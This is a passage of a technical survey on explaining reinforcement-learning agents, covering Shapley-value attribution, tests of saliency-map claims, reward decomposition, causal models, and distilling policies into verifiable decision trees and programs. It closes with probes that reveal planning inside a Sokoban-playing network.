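Blurring or removing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. If two signs give the robot the same information, removing only one doesn't change its decision, so both appear unimportant. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, avoid this problem because they are calculated using every combination of features.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduce the idea with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote and none can do so alone, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3. In general, the credit of feature $i$ is

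$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(C)$ is the result when only the features in $C$ are known. This amounts to revealing the features one by one in every possible order and averaging how much the result changes when feature $i$ appears. Shapley values are the only division of credit that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving equal credit to features that always contribute equally.

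For an agent, the meaning of the credit depends on what $v$ measures. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

- For an action, $v(C)$ is the average probability of that action across the states the agent visits in which the features in $C$ have their present values.
- For the return, $v(C)$ is what the agent would earn if it chose its action in this state from those average probabilities and acted normally everywhere else.
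- For a prediction, $v(C)$ is the average estimated return across the matching states, with the agent's behaviour left as it is.

Their example is a car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. At the first junction, both turns lead to the goal by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Direction and distance receive equal credit throughout:

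| What the credit explains | Each feature's credit at the first sign | Each feature's credit at the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| The turn the car takes | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| The return it earns | 0 | +2.5 |
| The prediction of its return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return, because the other turn is just as good. The sign also lowers the prediction from an average of 8.5 to 8, because it shows that the car is still far away. The −0.25 is therefore not a reason for the turn. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the conference paper that Beechey and colleagues extended, made this point about earlier practice. Shapley values applied to a value function explain its predictions and have no bearing on how well the agent performs.

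Noughts and crosses shows the gap more clearly. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so no square helps to predict the result and each gets zero credit for the prediction. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, its two marks in that line get the most credit for the return, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

Averaging over matching states can give credit to a feature the network does not use. Suppose the car's network uses only the arrow. In this small world each arrow always comes with the same distance, so the distance still gets 0.25 for the turn. Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative that mixes feature values freely and would give the distance no credit. But it needs the network's response to a sign reading "right, 2 miles", which the car never meets, and they prefer to avoid such states. The choice matters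 to a supervisor who suspects an agent of using a hint it should not have, because averaging over matching states can give part of the credit to any legitimate feature that carries the same information as the hint.

Computation is another obstacle, since the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature and reaches about 69 billion with 36. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the result for any combination and a second to predict the Shapley values directly. They checked the predictions on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, which still allows a typical error of up to 0.1. Training also converged on versions with up to 36 features, but nobody can calculate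 the exact values for the largest versions to check the predictions. Beechey and Şimşek leave user studies to later work.

### Testing the stories that people draw from maps

A saliency map marks places on a screen, and people interpret those marks to explain what the agent is doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps in 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Forty of these went beyond what the agent focused on to explain its behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver and mistaken it for an enemy.

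Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations by moving objects within the game. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which every object can be moved and the game renders the altered scene. Blurring or masking pixels, by contrast, produces images that the game cannot generate, and a network's response to them may mean little. They reasoned that if the agent has learned a concept, the saliency on that concept should persist when it appears somewhere else. They repeated each test with three kinds of saliency map.

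Saliency maps for Breakout highlight the gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, its best-known strategy. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole wall sideways, tunnel included. The saliency on the tunnel weakened when they moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right, and moving the ball and paddle with the wall did not restore the original pattern. The high saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position. However, they measured saliency and not the ball's path, so their results don't establish whether the agent could still exploit a tunnel in a new position.

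The second story came from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected performance, usually because the agent died early, so the agent did depend on the score in some way. But the saliency stayed close to its original pattern over time whether the agent played well or badly. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.274, so someone watching the map would have seen almost no sign that the agent was failing.

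The third story was that enemies become more salient as they approach, which would fit an agent that had learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues had formed this impression themselves from watching the saliency maps. Over 1,000 frames, the five enemies' distance had little or no relation to their saliency. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations between distance and saliency lay between −0.06 and 0.04.

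They recommend that any claim based on a saliency map state three things: which concepts are salient, what learned representation this implies, and what behaviour results. Researchers can then change the concept in the environment and check whether the saliency and the behaviour change as the claim predicts. For the warehouse robot, the claim might be that the spill is salient because the robot has learned to recognise wet floors and takes the longer way round them. If so, the robot should change its route when someone moves the spill to the long route, and should keep to the long route when only the spill's colour changes. If it also avoids a dry blue mat, the map correctly marked the spill's location as salient, but the claim that the robot had learned to recognise wet floors was wrong.

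Atrey and colleagues tested one type of agent on two deterministic games, which is a narrow basis for judging all saliency maps. They conclude only that the maps are useful for exploring and not for explaining, which fits the earlier results well. In Ms. Pacman, researchers used the map to find a possible fault, which they then confirmed in the reward function. The researchers did no such check in Pong, where they could have moved the ball to see whether the paddle followed.

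Shapley values need the same care. Their fairness conditions govern only how a method divides the credit, so they are not evidence that an agent has learned the concept a reader associates with a feature.

### Splitting a value into named rewards

The robot's Q-values add the rewards for delivery and slipping into one number. Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019), whose work Atrey and colleagues list among the alternatives to saliency maps, keep the parts separate in a method called reward decomposition. If the reward is a sum of types $c$, then so is the return, and the expected return splits in the same way:

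$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

Subtracting the parts for one action from the parts for another gives the reasons for preferring it:

| Reward type | Long route | Short route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Slipping | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | +3 |

The long route scores 2 lower than the short route on delivery but 5 higher on slipping, so its total is 3 higher. A manager who thinks the robot is too slow can now see that it takes longer to reduce its risk of slipping. If falls do little harm in this warehouse, the penalty for slipping is probably too high.

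The comparison also matches how people tend to ask for explanations. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, draw on psychological research to argue that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't say so. Someone who asks why a barn caught fire isn't helped by hearing that it contained oxygen, because the barns that didn't burn contained oxygen too. Listing only the long route's rewards has a similar weakness, since it omits what the agent would have earned on the short route.

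During training, each part has to estimate its own reward under the action that the whole agent would choose. If each part instead used the action that was best for its own reward, the delivery part would estimate 10, based on the short route, and the slipping part would estimate −1, based on the long route. The sum would be 9, which is more than any real route is worth.

The method also requires a reward that divides into parts with names people understand. A game that rewards only winning has a single part, and so does the boat race scored in points. A reward model trained on people's overall preferences outputs one number, and splitting it into "helpful" and "polite" would require a model trained to score those qualities separately. Even named parts leave much unexplained. The −6 for slipping combines the chance of a fall with the penalty for one, and the table doesn't connect it to the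 wet patch on the floor. Saliency maps and reward parts therefore explain different aspects of a decision, and researchers have compared the two in user studies, with the reward parts shown as bars.

### Altered scenes and causal models

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the situation that would have led the agent to act differently. For the robot, it could be a picture of the same junction with a dry floor, where the robot takes the short route. People can see at once what differs, without interpreting a coloured patch.

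Olson and colleagues (2019, 2021) produced such pictures for Atari agents with a generative network, which creates images. The network alters the game scene so that the agent takes a different action. It is hard to keep the altered scene both close to the original and possible in the game. If the new picture shows half a spaceship, the agent's response to it may be as poor a guide to normal play as its response to a blur. Other changes to the scene might also change the action, just as the robot might also have taken the short route if the parcel had been urgent.

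A structural causal model represents what leads to what, with a variable for each relevant quantity and an equation that calculates it from its direct causes. In 2020, Madumal and colleagues introduced action influence models, which add the agent's actions to such a model. With an action influence model of the warehouse, the manager could ask why the robot did not take the short route. The model would trace the consequences of that choice, from wet floor to likely fall to lost reward, and compare them with those of the route the robot took. Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on people who watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, and found that the explanations helped them predict what an agent would do.

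The designer has to draw the graph of causes in advance, a limitation that *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out. If the designer leaves lighting out of the graph, no explanation will mention it, even if the robot has learned to avoid dark corridors. Later methods therefore try to learn the causal structure from data.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a structural causal model alongside the policy. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the derivative of that prediction with respect to each feature measures the feature's importance. The explanations varied 82% less than random attributions, but almost any systematic method should be more consistent than random attribution. A more basic problem is that the model describes the environment, not the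 policy. It can show that a wet floor causes falls even if the robot avoids the spill for some other reason, such as its colour.

*CausalXRL* (2026) concentrates more on the agent's decisions. It first extracts readable features from the agent's recorded experience. It then estimates which features depend causally on which, using a statistical framework that compares what happens under one condition with what would have happened under another. From these estimates it builds a global graph that summarises the agent's strategy and local models that answer questions about one situation. The time needed to estimate the dependencies grows with the square of the number of features, whereas the time needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each new feature. The models predicted the agents' behaviour accurately on four benchmarks, which is a useful check of fidelity, but a model can predict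 well from features that are only correlated with the real cause. The evidence from users is weaker still, as participants' feedback suggests only that the explanations could be useful.

### Explaining a pattern of behaviour

Some problems do not show in any single decision. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that responds to 10% of all requests with "The Final Countdown". Each time, the song may be a reasonable choice, so explaining that choice would not reveal the problem. An explanation of the whole policy would be too broad, because most of it would concern other requests. Rachum and colleagues classified the methods in three surveys by what they explain, and counted 105 papers on single actions, 11 on sequences and 192 on whole policies. None of the methods let a user pick out one recurring behaviour and ask for its cause.

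Their proposal is to define a behaviour as a number. A behaviour measure is any function

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

that takes a policy and returns a higher value the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. In their examples, the measure averages some function of the agent's action probabilities over a fixed set of observations. Suppose the warehouse manager collects 200 camera images of junctions with a spill on the short route. In 180 of them, the robot takes the short route with probability 0.05, and in 20 dimly lit ones with probability 0.9. The measure is

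$$m(\pi) = \frac{180 \times 0.05 + 20 \times 0.9}{200} = 0.135$$

The manager can now ask why this number is so high without having to explain any particular accident. Because the observations are fixed, $m$ changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so researchers can calculate which parameter changes raise or lower it.

Rachum and colleagues describe how they would adapt three existing methods to this purpose. The first traces the influence of individual pieces of training experience, and could identify the deliveries that taught the robot to cross spills in poor light. The second, Shapley values, could divide $m$ among the input features. The third looks for the smallest change to a policy that would achieve a chosen return, and could be adapted to look for the smallest change that would lower $m$ to, say, 0.02. They built a driving simulator in which others can measure behaviours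 this way, but they did not implement any of the explanation methods, so it is not yet known whether the explanations would help anyone.

The definition also leaves the hardest choice to the user, which is deciding which images to average over. An average of 0.135 looks like a mild tendency across all junctions, but the average over the dim images alone would be 0.9. A manager who had not thought of the lighting would have no reason to look at the dim images separately, and if the collection contained none, the average would be a reassuring 0.05.

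## Replacing the network with a readable policy: decision trees and programs

With saliency maps, reward decomposition and counterfactuals, the neural network still chooses the agent's actions, and researchers try to explain its choices afterwards. They can instead build a second policy that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program. This policy can replace the network or be used only to explain it.

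A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The warehouse robot's tree might first test for a spill on the short route. If there is one, the robot takes the long route. If not, the tree tests whether the parcel is urgent, and so on. Researchers usually obtain such a tree by distillation, training a simple model to copy a complex one.

### How VIPER extracts a tree

The simplest approach is to record the network's behaviour and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. But the tree rarely copies the network perfectly, and one wrong turn can take the robot into an aisle that the network never enters and the recording doesn't cover. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by running the tree and labelling the states it reaches with the actions the network would have taken. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler,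 Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked better than copying from recordings alone.

DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gives priority to the states where a mistake could cost the most:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
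2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing states with a probability proportional to a weight $w(s)$.
5. Fit a new tree to this training set and return to step 1.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The weight is

$$w(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

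where $\pi^*$ is the network's policy. If that policy is greedy, it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so $V^{\pi^*}(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ and the weight equals state importance, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. For the warehouse robot, this is 3 at the junction and 0.1 in the plain corridor, so VIPER is 30 times as likely to draw a given visit to the junction as a given visit to the corridor.

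Suppose the tree has room for only one more test. A test for the spill would correct 5 wrong turns at the junction, while a test for the robot's position would correct 40 wrong choices of side in the corridor. An unweighted count of errors would favour the position test. With VIPER's weights, the junction errors count for 5 × 3 = 15 and the corridor errors for 40 × 0.1 = 4, so VIPER adds the spill test. The tree still chooses the wrong side of the corridor, but that matters very little.

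The weight reflects the worst available action, which may not be the one the tree takes. If the robot could also wait for a cleaner, with a Q-value of 6.8, waiting by mistake would reduce the expected return by only 0.2, but the junction would still have a weight of 3. For networks that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities as Q-values. Like the entropy substitute for state importance, this can give the corridor too much weight.

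Bastani and colleagues constructed a task that shows why counting a copy's disagreements with the network can be misleading. The agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The network goes left and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. One copy always goes left, so it matches the network everywhere except at the turn-off, but it earns nothing. Another always goes right and disagrees with the network almost everywhere, but it finds a reward nearly as large at the other end.

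They also extracted trees for four control tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A node is either a test or a final action. The trees matched the network's perfect score in the first three tasks. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary for the reward they earn, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

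### What a proof about a tree covers

VIPER's main purpose was formal verification, which means proving that a property holds in every case within stated limits, including cases never simulated. Trees suit this because each leaf assigns an action to a region of states with simple boundaries, which a solver can handle efficiently.

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the paddle never misses in toy Pong. They combined the tree and the game's equations into one logical formula, then used a solver to search for any ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it, even though the tree had played perfectly in testing. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation, and the solver then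 proved that no failures remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

Such a proof depends on how accurately it models the environment. The cart-pole proof covers the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, the researchers did not have the game's equations, so they could not prove that the tree never loses. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action, which took under three seconds for each of five states. A verification tool for neural networks, applied to a separately trained network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Networks can therefore be verified in principle, but much more slowly than trees.

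The toy Pong proof applies to the repaired tree, not to the network it was distilled from. The network did not make the mistake that the solver found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it would fail from some other starting position. The proof would apply to the network only if the network behaved like the tree in every state relevant to the property, and distillation doesn't guarantee that.

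Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, worked out how much a small mismatch matters. They distilled the policies of five simulated drones that search a grid for targets. They measured fidelity as the share of test states in which the tree and the network choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)\big]$$

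Here $\hat\pi$ is the tree, $D$ is the set of test states, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The trees reached 97.9%. A model checker found that 16 of 18 desired properties held, including a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. In the worst case, though, every disagreement could lead to a collision, so the network's risk has only this bound:

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

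where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon = 1 - F$. With 200 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.021$, the last term is 4.2, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To guarantee a risk below 1%, the two policies could disagree at most once in about 28,600 decisions.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the network for 10,000 episodes and estimated its collision probability at 0.2%. This is good evidence for starting positions like those in the simulation, but they warn that it does not cover unfamiliar ones, such as drones that start close together. Even the 0.3% for the trees is not strictly proven, because the model checker relied on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in these estimates could add as much as 1.68 percentage points to the risk. They conclude that the risk would still be well below 1%, which cannot be right because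 the added error alone could exceed 1%.

### Programs as policies

A program can do arithmetic and use past observations, which a plain decision tree cannot. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. Their sketch allowed if-then rules that switch between standard engineering controllers, which adjust an output according to the gap between a sensor reading and a target.

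The search starts from a program that roughly imitates a trained network. It then drives with that program, records what the network would have done in the same situations, and looks among similar programs for the one whose actions best match the network's. It repeats this until the reward stops improving. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap.

One resulting program controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors. With $r_t$ for the latest engine-speed reading and $\tau$ for the target, it calculates

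$$a_t = 3.97\,(\tau - r_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=t-4}^{t}(\tau - r_i) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

The target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise. If the engine speed is steady at 0.42, the output is about +0.08 in the centre and −0.08 elsewhere. An engineer can see from this that the car slows down when it drifts off the centre line.

Verma and colleagues proved some properties of this program, for example that the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 between steps when the engine speed has been nearly constant. They also proved that its output stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but these limits are of little practical use because the simulator cuts off extreme values.

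The program was slower than the network on the two training tracks, taking 1:02 per lap against 0:54 on one and 2:39 against 1:50 on the other. On four unfamiliar tracks, the program finished every time and the network always crashed. This looked like strong evidence that programs generalise better.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program succeeded because it drove slowly. They trained new networks with half as much reward for speed. On the easier training track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap, and about 70% to 75% of those also finished each of the two unfamiliar tracks. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 learned to complete a lap, but all four also finished both unfamiliar tracks. Generalisation therefore did not require a readable policy, though most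 of the new networks failed to learn even their training track.

### Trees trained directly

Developers can avoid mismatches between a tree and a network by training the tree itself with reinforcement learning. This is difficult because a tree's tests are all-or-nothing. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes no action, so the standard training methods have no gradient to use for adjusting it.

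Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoid this problem with a method called SYMPOL. The tree uses hard tests to choose actions, but the method treats them as smooth when calculating each update. PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, can then train the tree much as it would train a network. A separate neural network estimates values during training but is not used to choose actions afterwards.

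Marton and colleagues compared these trees with networks and with trees distilled from networks:

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree (up to 8 tests deep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 |

Higher (less negative) rewards are better. The SYMPOL trees averaged 50.5 nodes across all tasks, and the distilled trees averaged 291.6. Direct training therefore produced smaller trees, which also performed better in these three tasks. But in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, neither kind of tree came close to 200, the reward that counts as solving the task.

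Small trees may still be able to land the craft in LunarLander. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) started with a tree that had 1,024 final actions, for a version of the task with continuous controls. They pruned it to 32 and it still averaged a reward of 206, although the reward varied widely between episodes. This result isn't directly comparable with SYMPOL's, which came from a different version of the task, but it suggests that SYMPOL scored poorly partly because small trees are hard to train.

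The best argument for a readable policy in this work comes from DistShift, a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. SYMPOL solved it reliably. When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they saw that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, without testing for the goal. This was enough because the goal was always in the same corner. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. After they retrained the agent with random positions, the new tree tested for the goal and solved the changed layouts.

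Neural networks failed in the same way when the layout changed, but nobody could have seen the reason by reading their weights. This is an easy example because DistShift's designers built the environment to expose this kind of failure, and a developer who knew that the goal never moved might have suspected the problem without a decision tree.

### Measuring how readable a policy is

A decision tree isn't always readable, and testing readability with people is expensive. Kohler and colleagues propose two substitutes that a computer can measure. The time a policy takes to choose an action represents the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy.

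Raw measurements would mostly reflect how well the software was optimised, so they first rewrite every policy as plain Python with each operation written out, a step they call unfolding. For MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one unfolded policy calculates three scores from the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$:

$$\begin{aligned} y_{\text{left}} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\ y_{\text{none}} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\ y_{\text{right}} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 \end{aligned}$$

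The highest score determines which way the car pushes. At $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.01$, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce this decision, but the strategy is hard to see in the formulas. It is obvious in a SYMPOL tree for a similar version of the task, whose main rule is to accelerate left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive. Both policies are quick to execute, so neither measure fully captures this difference.

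Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small neural networks. Trees looked more readable than small networks when measured by the time taken to compute a decision, because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a small network could look more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No type of policy gave the best balance of readability and reward in every environment. A small network did best in LunarLander and a tree did best in Pong.

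Kohler and colleagues support their measures by pointing out that earlier user studies also found trees easier to understand than formulas. But they did not ask anyone to read their distilled policies, and the earlier studies tested classifiers.

### Input features, size and unfamiliar states

A test such as "is the spill on the short route?" requires an input that represents the spill. A camera image consists of thousands of pixel values, and a tree that tests whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6 would be no easier to understand than a network. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues copied a network that worked from images, but they gave the tree the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. In the drone experiment, trees given only the drones' raw observations had a fidelity of 78.2%. Designing 50 candidate features by hand raised it to 97.9%.

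Readers also have to understand what a tree's features mean. For a user study, *ReShap* (2026) lists questions about a tree that use values such as 6909.615 for "Feature 2". Participants could follow such a tree to the correct action without knowing what situation it describes. To give a tree a readable feature for spills in the warehouse, engineers would probably need another neural network to detect them in the camera image. Any proof about the tree would then depend on that detector being right.

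Size is a problem even when the features are clear. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports useful controllers with at most 31 tests, but tasks with more complex movement need far more. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 final actions, and their half-cheetah tree still scored only 5,023 against the network's 8,898. In Seaquest, where the state has 180 dimensions, none of the policies that Kohler and colleagues distilled solved the game. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses tests that combine several features, such as the difference in height between the ball and the paddle. One such test can replace many simple ones, but it takes more effort to read.

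Pruning makes a distilled tree smaller. The method that worked best for Ringer and Tokic removes the branches that the agent uses least, runs the smaller tree, and restores a branch if the reward drops too far. This could be dangerous in rare emergencies, such as a person stepping in front of the warehouse robot. The branch for stopping would be among the least used, and if no test delivery included such an emergency, the reward would not drop and the branch would not be restored.

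Distillation has the same limitation, because a tree learns only from states encountered during data collection. VIPER widens this range by running the tree itself, but an unfinished tree makes mistakes, which is acceptable only in a simulator. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) offers a method that can learn from experience collected earlier, which avoids this risk but limits the copy to what that experience contains.

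Even in familiar states, small differences can add up over time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree for balancing a pole on a cart closely matched the network's outputs in a state-by-state comparison. But when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between a few fixed levels of force, whereas the network had varied the force smoothly. On a real machine, this switching could wear out the motor.

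### Running the tree or explaining the network

If engineers let the tree control the robot, the tree's explanations are exact, and any mismatch with the old network matters only for performance. The engineers have to decide whether exact explanations are worth the lost reward. That decision is easy in cart-pole, where a three-node tree performs perfectly, but hard for the half-cheetah.

If the network stays in control, each mismatch is a potential false explanation. For example, someone who used the unrepaired toy Pong tree to understand the network would have wrongly concluded that the network's paddle oscillates near the edge of the screen.

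Reward is a poor check on this use of a tree. In the standard version of LunarLander, the tree that Ringer and Tokic distilled earned 233 and its network only 149, so the tree must have acted differently in ways that affected reward. VIPER's weights are also better suited to a tree that will control the agent. They let the tree ignore decisions that have little effect on reward, but a supervisor may want to know about those decisions. And because the weights come from the network's Q-values, VIPER, like HIGHLIGHTS, can give too little weight to states where those values are wrong.

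Fidelity is a more direct check, but a high score can be misleading. At 97.9%, a tree still disagrees with its network about four times in a 200-step episode. A high score is also almost meaningless if the agent always takes the same action. *ReShap* notes that in two Atari games, recordings of one kind of agent contained only one action, so a surrogate that always output that action would have scored 100% on them.

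A tree can agree with the network in every recorded state and still rely on different features. For example, if every spill in the training data was blue, a tree that tests for wet floors could match a network that responds to blue patches. Only a new test, such as showing the network a dry blue mat, would reveal the difference.

Researchers can use a surrogate's rules to design such tests. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts compact rules from a network and mirrors them. If the warehouse robot handles spills on the left well, the mirrored rule describes the same manoeuvre for spills on the right. The researchers override the network's decisions with the mirrored rule and measure the reward. If the reward rises, they have found a situation that the network handles badly, even if the original rule copied the network's behaviour imperfectly.

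## Reading the network's internal computations

Researchers can also find out which features the network relies on by examining its activations, the numbers it calculates between the input and the choice of action. They have done this most thoroughly for agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They have also studied agents that play chess, a platform game and a maze game.

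### Probes and the three-step test

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. Most are linear, which means that they give each possible answer $k$ a score

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights learned for that answer. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. For the warehouse robot, engineers could record the activations at thousands of junctions, label each junction "wet" or "dry", and train a probe to tell them apart.

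If this probe is right at 95% of new junctions, the activations contain information about the floor, but the robot's choice of route may not depend on it. The camera image contains the same information, and the network's early layers may pass it on even if the later layers ignore it. The probe might also combine the activations in a way that the network never does, or detect something that usually accompanies a spill, such as a warning sign.

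Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a test with three steps:

1. Train probes for concepts that the agent would need if it worked in the suspected way.
2. Follow what the probes read as the network computes, and check whether it develops as the suspected process would.
3. Change the activations so that the probe reads something else, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

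As a last step, engineers could intervene by adding the probe's weights for "wet" to the robot's activations at a dry junction. If the robot then took the long route, and adding random weights of the same size had no such effect, they would have good evidence that its choice depends on what the probe reads.

Bush and colleagues asked whether an agent can learn to plan without being given a world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

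### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban suits this question because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and it updates this memory three times before every move. Researchers already suspected that the agent planned, because it solves more levels when they make it wait a few steps before its first move.

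Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts on every square of the board. The first is whether the agent will later step onto the square, and from which direction. The second is whether the agent will later push a box off the square, and in which direction. The correct labels are known only after the episode ends, so a probe that reads them from the activations is predicting what the agent will do.

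Each probe's input was only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. Similar probes trained on the raw board for comparison did far worse. The activations therefore hold information about the agent's future moves that such a simple probe can't extract from the board alone. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the raw-board probes considerably but made little difference to the activation probes. This suggests that the agent stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

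The predictions form paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The researchers tracked how these paths developed from one memory update to the next. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short, blocked route and then a longer one that worked. In others, a box's path switched to a different target.

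These observations come from examples the researchers picked out, but they also measured the probes' accuracy across 1,000 episodes. They held the agent still for the first five steps of each episode, which gave it 15 extra memory updates. The probes predicted its later moves more accurately over those updates, as they should if the agent was improving a plan.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design on harder levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They also investigated the agent's odd habit of sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1.

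They suspected that the circles gave the network time to compute, and tested this. The decoded plan was less accurate at the start of a circle than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases that the probe finds. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Holding the agent still for its first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.

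In another test, the researchers stopped the agent just before it walked in a circle and made it wait for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of the levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps. So the agent mostly needed the time rather than the movement. Someone watching only a recording could easily have mistaken the circling for confusion.

### Changing the plan

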